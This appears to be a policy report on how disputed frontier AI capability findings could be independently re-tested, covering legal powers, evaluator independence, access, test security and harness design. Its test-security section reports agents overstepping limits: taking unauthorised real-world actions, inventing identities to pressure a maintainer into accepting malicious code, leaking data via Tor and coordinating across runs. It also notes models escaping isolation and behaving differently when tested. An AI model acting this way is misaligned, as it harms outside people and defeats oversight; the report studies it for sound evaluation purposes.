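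Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urge the Commission to move faster. They want it to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, by fining providers and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers say about their own results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter.

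That capacity is still small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety across the whole Office. Appointed experts could add to this, but in late November the European Commission's *Call for participants* was still inviting proposals for a January 2027 workshop on how outside evaluators might work inside AI companies.

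It is also not entirely clear which models the powers cover. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. If a company keeps a model for internal use, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the July break-in, lawyers may have to settle whether the Act covers it before anyone can order a re-test.

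### The United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, led to a US government framework for testing AI models for dangerous cyber abilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in early August that officials had completed the framework on time and that it invites developers to take part but does not require them to.

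The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the order, a small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

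Under the order, the developer does not set the threshold, which is one advantage over re-running a company's test. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so it could not help with a dispute over a biology finding such as Astra's. Developers can also decline to take part, and the order gives critics who doubt a developer's finding no right to ask for a test.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standards and makes the final decision on whether a model meets them. The Federation objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the agency used a weak harness and decided that a dangerous model was not covered, the public would not know the threshold, the score or the method. The developer could then truthfully say that its model had been through government testing.

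A published benchmark could show attackers which skills to look for and let developers train their models to the test. The Federation would therefore keep the assessments classified and have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check them. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would keep the final decision.

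An extra assessor would add time and cost, which the Federation considers manageable. A bigger weakness is that the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They could probably recognise a badly designed test, but they might find it awkward to keep disputing a result that the NSA's director wanted. Since their reports would presumably be classified too, an outside critic would still have to take the result on trust.

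### California

California's SB 53, the state law at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, does more to help critics get information than to help them get a test. It requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

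California's SB 53 gives no official the power to order a new capability test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that under the law the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies a role in verifying what the companies say. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

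The law could still compel a re-test indirectly. A company's framework has to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company promised in its framework to allow an independent re-test whenever an outside expert raised a well-founded objection, it would break the law by refusing. But the company does not have to make that promise, and it can amend its framework later as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

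SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An independent re-test might provide evidence of such a statement, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that honestly failed to find an ability would probably not be liable. The Attorney General might demand records during an investigation, and a court could conceivably let an expert examine the model during a lawsuit, but this would be a slow way to find out whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

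### The United Kingdom

AISI has a strong technical record but no legal power to demand access to a model. It has usually tested new models before release with the developers' agreement, but this arrangement came under strain in September 2026.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said the reason was that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

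Neither company had confirmed the report when Kelly wrote. The White House had reportedly asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, so AISI could have received the models after the American review, but it is unclear whether it did. AISI could also test the public versions once they were on sale. It stood to lose the chance to test before release and perhaps the use of versions that the public never gets, such as helpful-only ones.

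AISI may be independent of the developer, but it needs the developer's consent to re-test a model, and the developer may listen to its own government first. This is a serious limitation for anyone seeking a re-test. If the US government had already accepted a below-threshold finding, it would have little reason to push a foreign institute to check it quickly.

### A state with no frontier developer

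Suppose that Kenya's government doubts an American company's finding that a new model is below the company's danger threshold for biology. Most countries would be in the same position, since only a few host a frontier developer. A model available online could help an attacker in Kenya, or one targeting Kenya, as easily as one in California.

Kenya could begin by asking AISI or CAISI to run the test. Either institute would need the company's cooperation, and neither is obliged to answer Kenya. An institute that had already tested the model might say privately whether it shared the concern, but its agreement with the developer could prevent it from passing on details. The September episode suggests that the US government might also object to a British test it had not approved.

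Kenya is a member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which it helped to launch in November 2024 with the EU and eight other countries. American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone could download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up answers. Later joint tests covered AI agents.

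These exercises helped the institutes learn to test in comparable ways, which would make a future re-test more credible, but they were not set up to judge a contested finding. The network cannot make a company hand over a model, and a member has no right to make the others investigate one. Kenya could propose a joint test, but it would need willing partners and, if the weights were not public, the developer's cooperation.

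The EU has the legal power that the network lacks, but Kenya is outside the EU. Kenyan experts could send evidence to members of the scientific panel and hope they consider it. Up to a fifth of the panel can come from outside the EU and the other European Economic Area countries, although members do not represent their governments. A Kenyan company that sold an AI system in Europe built on the disputed model might qualify to complain as a downstream provider. In either case the Commission would be looking at compliance with EU law and risks to the EU, so it might pay little attention to a model that was dangerous mainly because it was good at Swahili.

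An EU member with no frontier developer of its own has more influence, because it has a representative on the AI Board, which the AI Office must consult before an evaluation. Through the Board, it can press for a test or object if the Office seems too ready to accept a company's account, but it cannot order the Office to act.

Kenya's remaining option is to run its own test. It can buy ordinary access to a public model without anyone's permission, and if it clearly got the model to do the dangerous task, the developer would find the result hard to dismiss. A failure would prove little, because the public version refuses dangerous requests and the developer may suspend an account that keeps making them. Kenya would also be testing whatever version the company was offering that day, which might not match the one in the disputed report. It could not run the test at all if the company had not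 released the model.

Downloadable weights remove most of these difficulties. Kenyan researchers could keep an exact copy, train away its refusals, give it their own harness and run it for as long as they could afford. No developer or foreign government could cut them off. But anyone else could do the same, and nobody could recall the copies already in circulation. A late finding that the model was above the threshold would therefore be less useful than it would be for a model whose developer could still withdraw it.

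A state can also change its own law. The EU got its powers by setting conditions for access to its market, and Kenya could likewise require any company that sells a model there to accept an independent test. But a company would worry less about losing Kenya's market than Europe's, and might withdraw. Several smaller countries acting together would have more leverage, particularly if they recognised one another's tests so that a developer did not face a dozen separate ones.

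### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives a state like Kenya a much stronger right than it has over AI models. Under Article IX, any member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state if it is concerned that the other state is breaking the treaty. The requesting state doesn't need a chemical industry, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, carry out the inspection.

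The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. An inspection therefore goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a full scientific panel needs 31 votes to send an alert, and the AI Office can then close it.

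Under rules known as managed access, the inspected state can cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate how much access inspectors get, to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the two sides agree to extend it.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and there are plausible reasons why. The request amounts to a public accusation, and the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. The accuser has to supply the information behind its concern, which could expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspected state looks innocent, and the Council can consider whether the accuser abused its right and should pay some of the cost. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred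 some cheating, but it is hard to know how much.

States have found it easier to invite inspectors to their own territory. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to collect its own samples. OPCW-approved laboratories examined them and confirmed Britain's identification of the agent. This was closer to a re-test than a challenge inspection, because Britain had made the original finding and wanted others to believe it.

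When inspectors send samples away for analysis, the treaty requires at least two approved laboratories to examine them. The inspected state may keep a portion or take a duplicate so that it can check the result itself. In the Salisbury case, the OPCW also gave the laboratories a control sample it had prepared, to check that their methods were working. Russia's foreign minister later drew attention to another chemical that a laboratory had found, and the OPCW explained that it came from the control sample.

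Much of this could be adapted to AI models. An agreement could let any member request a test, which would go ahead unless a large majority objected. Two evaluators could separately test the same version of a model, which would be easier to arrange than with soil or blood because a model can be copied exactly. The developer could store a sealed copy and publish its digital fingerprint, so that both sides could later confirm which version the evaluators had tested. Evaluators could prove their competence on a control model whose abilities the organisers already knew. Managed access would also suit AI models fairly well, since testers can run a model on the developer's computers without taking the weights away.

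Laboratory results would be harder to interpret for an AI model than for a chemical sample. Two competent evaluators may score the same model differently if their elicitation differs, whereas competent chemists should agree on whether a sample contains a nerve agent. Even two matching low scores would be much weaker evidence than matching results in chemistry, because both teams may have failed to draw out the same ability.

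Sharing a model for re-testing also carries a different danger from sharing a soil sample. A laboratory that receives a full copy of a model's weights has the potentially dangerous model itself, whereas a few grams of contaminated soil provide only evidence of a weapon. A developer would have good reason to resist sending copies to several countries, and those countries might have good reason to agree with the developer.

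The Chemical Weapons Convention defines the weapons it bans, so inspectors know what would count as a breach, but no treaty does this for AI models. AI developers write most of their own capability thresholds, word them differently from one another and can revise them. Before any state could challenge a below-threshold finding in this way, governments would have to agree on at least one threshold that applied to every developer.

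They would also need to persuade the countries where the developers are based. Many states have chemical plants, so a government that joined the Convention accepted inspections at home in return for the right to request them abroad. With frontier AI, a few countries would receive nearly all the inspections and the rest would mostly request them. The United States would give foreign testers access to its most valuable companies and get little access in return, unless China joined too. Countries without developers would have to offer something else, such as access to their markets or a promise to accept one agreed test in place of many national ones.

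## Choosing the evaluator and securing access

Once a developer agrees to a re-test, or the EU's AI Office orders one, someone has to choose who runs it. Most people who hear the result will never see the tasks or transcripts, so they will have to judge it largely by who produced it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose contributors come from more than two dozen institutions, concludes that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. It also finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

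### Independent of whom

Both the developer and the complainant have an interest in the result. For example, a low score would embarrass a campaign group that has publicly accused a company of underrating its model. But people who ask for an independent evaluator usually mean one that is independent of the developer.

The body that set the threshold is a less obvious source of bias. It may apply the threshold it intended rather than the one it wrote, and it may be slow to admit that it drew the line in the wrong place. OpenAI and Google wrote their own thresholds, so a tester independent of the developer is also independent of the threshold's author. When a government sets the threshold, as the NSA does for the classified American cyber test, a tester independent of the developer may not be independent of the threshold's author.

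| Evaluator | Independent of the developer? | Independent of the complainant? | Independent of the threshold's author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Mostly, but it may need the developer's cooperation | Yes, unless its own government raised the dispute | Yes if the developer wrote it, doubtful if its own government did |
| Non-profit evaluator | Partly: it can refuse payment but usually needs free access | Doubtful if the complainant belongs to the same movement | Usually, unless it helped to write the threshold |
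| Contractor working for the developer | No | Usually | No if the developer wrote it, usually yes if a government did |

AISI argues that state evaluators can bring national security expertise that others lack. It is part of a government department and has no commercial stake in a model's release, but it works closely with the companies it tests. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, and the UK government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere commit those companies to work with the institute. AISI keeps its methods confidential and publishes only selected results, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether these relationships have affected its work.

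AISI could also end up testing models against thresholds it helped write. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI has drawn on work with CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). It does not seek to impose requirements, but the eventual standards could include capability thresholds. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* raises a similar objection to an American plan for reviewing models, arguing that a working group the companies help to design is not independent enough.

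Critics distrust non-profit evaluators for opposing reasons. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. A developer could reasonably raise such ties if the complainant came from the same circles, though they do not show that a test was biased. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by someone who wants to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that outside evaluation has ended up helping the AI companies. It names METR, AISI and Apollo Research, which is best known for testing whether models scheme.

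A developer's contractor is a poor choice to re-test a disputed finding, even if it is technically excellent. In November 2026, OpenAI engaged Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, to examine its training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it would not satisfy a complainant who already distrusted OpenAI.

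Every kind of evaluator has weaknesses, so it may be best to appoint two whose weaknesses differ, such as a government institute and a non-profit, and have them agree beforehand on how to interpret conflicting results.

### The criteria in EU law

Under Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755, when the Commission judges whether an outside expert it appoints to test a model is independent of AI providers, it must consider any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources the expert shares with them. It must also consider contracts between the expert and any provider, not just the one whose model is in dispute, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. The Commission must take its own earlier appointments of the expert into account too, presumably because a regular appointee may come to depend on the work. Every expert must make a declaration of interest and remain independent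 throughout the appointment.

The Commission has to weigh these links, but under the article none of them automatically disqualifies an evaluator. A strict ban on recent contracts would probably exclude most of the people who know how to do the job. Even an unpaid agreement that gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model is probably a contract.

The developer can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations". The European Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high bar should stop a company from rejecting competent testers until it gets a sympathetic one. The complainant has no matching right to object.

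The criteria in Article 3 barely cover independence from the complainant. Under Article 4, the Commission normally chooses experts through an open call or from a standing list, but it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. A panel member who had voted for an alert about a model could therefore test that model. The declaration of interest might reveal the vote, and a cautious Commission would choose someone else, because a developer whose model received a high score would certainly point out the vote.

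### Funding and goodwill

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer for access. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens. It labels most of its reports on closed models, including those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as partnerships. It could report on DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement because anyone could download the weights.

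An evaluator who embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model. This worry can influence a report even if the company makes no threats, as METR's admission about its drafting of the Hugging Face investigation shows. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) also found many open questions about the field's independence.

Evaluators reply that they can protect themselves with published terms. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under terms that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo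 can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

These terms are much better than a general duty of confidentiality, because readers learn where something is missing. But they don't guarantee that the company will invite Apollo back. A legal right of access, like the AI Office's, addresses that problem more directly.

### What the evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Each level specifies how much access evaluators have to the model and how much information they get about it.

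| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, with the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

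Charnock and colleagues believe the levels correspond to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A re-test of a disputed finding will often call for AL3, because the model's release or continued sale may depend on the result. The researchers based the levels on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not measure how much more a tester finds at each level, so the scheme is more useful for negotiating access than for predicting results.

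A challenger should still ask for each kind of access by name, because under this scheme a tester with black-box access might have both a helpful-only version of the model and the model's full reasoning, or neither. That could determine the result.

**The exact version.** If the evaluator tests a version other than the one in dispute, either side can blame the difference for a result it dislikes. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5, copies saved during development that may be weaker than the finished model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that AISI could not properly test the final configuration to check.

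The disputed version may also never be released to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer that expects a dispute should therefore keep the checkpoint it tested and let the evaluator continue using it after newer versions appear.

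Without a **helpful-only version** of the model, a tester may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on chemistry questions that were harmless enough not to trigger safety filters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Anyone who saw only the second test might have thought that o1 knew much less chemistry than GPT-4o.

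Bowen and colleagues had no access to helpful-only versions, so they used the harmless questions, which gave only a rough measure of dangerous knowledge. They want government institutes to have access to such versions under strict security. A tester who is denied access can try to bypass refusals with jailbreaks, but that takes time away from measuring the ability. Refusals seem to have made little difference in Astra's biology tests, but nobody would know that if OpenAI had not tested both versions.

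**Reasoning traces.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the tester can read it, it is much easier to tell whether a wrong answer came about because the model lacked the knowledge, misread the task or decided not to help. Charnock and colleagues think these traces can help testers distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit. The original testers' transcripts are also useful because they may show where the model got stuck.

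**Fine-tuning** means training the model further, for instance on examples of the task. A tester who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals without waiting for a helpful-only version, and may bring out abilities that no prompt would. Fine-tuning can also help uncover restrictions that a developer has hidden in the model. Another reason evaluators need white-box access, Apollo Research (2026) argues, is that some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it.

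If the evaluator has its own copy of the weights, the developer can't change the model, slow it down or cut off access partway through the re-test. The evaluator can also inspect any part of the model. But handing over the weights is the riskiest form of access. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders use many white-box tools while the weights stay with the developer. Such an interface is probably enough for most re-tests, provided it allows fine-tuning and the developer keeps it running.

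**Speed and volume.** Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of its attempts. A tester who makes 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while one who makes 300 has about a 95% chance. An attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked may not mind failing 99 times. A developer's ordinary limits on use could therefore unintentionally make a dangerous model appear harmless.

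**Time.** Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest category of evaluation time they use is more than 20 working days. Astra's attack on the hardened browser took 41 hours in all. A team that had a week and could do only one such run at a time could complete four, with almost no time left to fix a faulty test and repeat it.

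### What Article 2 can require

Article 2 of the regulation lets the Commission demand nearly everything on this list. Its decision can cover source code, weights, internal access, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. It can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees", and further if necessary, and can set a minimum speed and volume. The provider must ensure that no technical or other restriction materially impedes the evaluation.

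The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, so the Commission could not demand the weights without a reason related to that purpose. The regulation does not mention helpful-only versions by name. If the developer's own staff use one, the Commission could ask for it under employee-level access. If none exists, the Commission probably could not make the developer build one, but it could train away the refusals itself if it had the weights.

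The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity. This hides the test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to answer them, or work out what the evaluator suspected and prepare a defence. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, argues that current arrangements protect the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's.

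Switching off the logs would make it harder for the developer to find out exactly what happened if an evaluator misused a helpful-only model or lost a password. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails for protecting sensitive information about a model. A sensible compromise would be for the evaluator to keep complete logs itself, or give them to a third party that could open them only after a security incident.

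Voluntary access can fall far short of this, as it has at OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers have, depending on what it thinks each evaluation needs. METR is free to set its own priorities, but only within an agreed training run. The pilot's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they would not settle a dispute about capability.

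### How poor access makes a second failure nearly worthless

Suppose that, before a re-test, an impartial observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is above the threshold, and that the test never gives a high score to a model below it. A tester with good access would detect a model above the threshold 90% of the time, while a tester with poor access would detect it only 20% of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of access.

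If the well-equipped tester finds nothing, the observer should lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 9%, but if the poorly equipped tester finds nothing, only to about 44%. Even in the second case, a developer could truthfully announce that an independent institute had confirmed its finding.

The result is even less informative if both tests had the same weakness, such as using a version of the model that refused dangerous requests. An evaluator offered poor access should be willing to decline the job, and if it accepts, it should state in its report what access it asked for and did not get. Most evaluators will find it difficult to decline when that means getting no access at all.

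A high score obtained with poor access, however, still counts fully against the developer.

### Keeping the test secure

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to identify seven security risks. These include theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. Google, which has an obvious interest in the subject, supported the project, but the risks are real. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack.

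In July 2026, the models being tested were themselves a source of danger. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which the institute ran seven models through simulated computer networks in a total of 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the evaluation within about an hour.

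In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that several of the actions had come close to succeeding.

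AISI traced the behaviour partly to its own choices. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and the runs had no purpose-built monitoring. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The faulty prompt was not the full explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the correct instructions. AISI could not tell how far the agents knew they were acting in the real world.

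The attempts were also not fully separate, which is a problem for measurements that count successes across attempts. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On October 1, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume, because the institute had strengthened its security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Anyone who needed AISI to re-test a dangerous cyber model that August or September would probably have had to wait.

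Other evaluators have also had trouble containing models. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests by Irregular that were supposed to be isolated from it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that in October, during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff but accessed no private data. An evaluator's ability to contain a model should therefore count heavily in the choice. Article 3 already requires the Commission to assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them.

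### Safety against realism

AISI had left the internet open because real attackers can download tools, read documentation and look up their targets, and a test without these things may underestimate what a model could do for them. Creating the same conditions safely can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), published four days before AISI's alarm went off, reports one evaluator's account of the problem. He said that to test responsibly whether models could exploit serious unknown flaws, his team would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A frontier AI company suggested that he let its model search for new flaws on the open internet.

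If a model with no internet access breaks into a well-defended network, the result is more impressive because the model had no outside help. If it fails, the developer's critics can reasonably reply that an attacker would have had more resources. Tighter test security therefore tends to produce more below-threshold results and makes each one weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold.

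AISI's answer is to control access in detail and require testers to justify it. For example, a tester could allow downloads from an approved collection of software but block messages to strangers. That should preserve much of the realism in a test of whether a model can find and exploit a flaw. This approach works less well if the threat model includes tricking people, because testers can't let a model practise on the public. They would have to use volunteers or simulated people, who may be easier or harder to fool than a real target.

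The new controls also make it harder to compare results. If a developer tested a model with open internet access and AISI re-tests it without, the restriction alone may lower the score. Evaluators could estimate this effect by running an older, less dangerous model on the same tasks with and without the controls. If its score falls sharply with the controls on, a low score for the disputed model is weak evidence that it is below the danger threshold.

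## Rebuilding the test: harness, tools and compute budget

An evaluator with the right version of the model and plenty of time can still repeat the first testers' mistakes. Most of these are honest mistakes, in which the testers choose a harness, tools and a token budget that seem reasonable, see the model do badly, and don't check how many of the failures came from the set-up.

### Two re-runs from 2024

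Two early re-runs of public cyber benchmarks suggest how large the effect can be. Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) included tests in which a language model read the source code of a small flawed program and had to supply an input that exploited the flaw. No model did very well, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand of Project Zero, Google's security research team, re-ran two groups of these tests under the name Project Naptime. Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo improving with a new harness comes from this re-run.

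Meta had told the model to reply with the answer and nothing else, so it could not reason in writing or try an input to see what the program did. The Naptime harness allowed up to 16 steps and supplied a code browser, Python, a debugger and an automatic check of whether an attack had worked. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt, to confirm that they could get roughly Meta's scores, so readers can see how much each change added. These are the scores of one model, GPT-4 Turbo, out of 1:

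| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption (corrected tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32, with a tool that makes crashes easier to detect |
| Naptime harness, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime harness, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, where the model has to overrun a program's memory, 20 attempts with the old prompt helped much less than one attempt with the new harness. The gain on the memory corruption tests was smaller, and at first it looked bigger than it was. Many of the test programs contained a line that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it and reran the tests, the best score by any model fell from 0.76 to 0.58.

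They still thought models needed to improve substantially before making much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Meta's scores had been far too low, but its practical conclusion still partly held.

The other re-run used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level. In a "capture the flag" (CTF) puzzle, the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text, the flag. GPT-4 had originally solved 40 of the 100, Google DeepMind had reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and a project with an elaborate harness had reached 72 of 100. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 81 of 85, or 95%, with simple methods.

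That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the researchers, at Palisade Research, used newer models and left out 15 puzzles, most of which needed internet resources that were unavailable. Their own experiments provide a fairer comparison. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 remaining puzzles in one attempt with a harness much like the original, and 43 with ten attempts. With the improved harness and five attempts, it solved 79. Some of the answers may have been in its training data, but the researchers believe most of the improvement is genuine.

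These puzzles are now too easy for the leading models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses InterCode-CTF to test small models that run on personal computers. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly 100% of even the longest tasks in AISI's own suite of narrow cyber tasks with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks would take a human expert up to 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as explaining that without the token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate how long a task the models can handle.

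*ExploitGym* is one of the harder tests, with 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. The strongest models exploit a "non-trivial fraction" of them. Better elicitation can reveal more capability only on tests like this, where the model still fails often. If the first testers used a test that every recent model passes, a re-tester needs to find harder tasks before improving the harness.

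### Harnesses that lose track, and missing tools

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task produces far more than that. The original InterCode harness showed the model only its last five actions and 500 characters of each result. Turtayev and colleagues restored the full history and allowed 3,500 characters per result. Missing history is usually easy to spot in a transcript, because the agent repeats a command or searches again for a password it has already found.

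When a model's context window runs short of space, the usual fix is compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model tries to break into) when the harness used compaction. A tester who left compaction out would have underestimated GPT-5.5 without making an obvious mistake.

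The harness may also be unfamiliar to the model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found reports that developers' training can make models perform worse in open-source harnesses. OpenAI asks outside testers of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. That is a sensible minimum, but the re-tester should also use other harnesses, because the test may contradict OpenAI's own findings.

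A more elaborate harness can lower a model's score. On the corrected memory corruption tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.22 in one attempt with Naptime and 0.27 with Meta's bare prompt and the crash-detecting tool. Naptime scored higher only with more attempts. Glazunov and Brand noted that smaller models had trouble chaining the tool calls together. A re-tester should therefore keep the simple set-up as a comparison.

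Missing tools are simpler to deal with, because the transcript fills with error messages when the model keeps calling a program that isn't installed. Turtayev and colleagues read their logs and installed the programs the model had tried to use. Without these programs, the best agent solved 78 puzzles instead of 81. Cutting the time allowed for each command from five minutes to ten seconds had the same effect.

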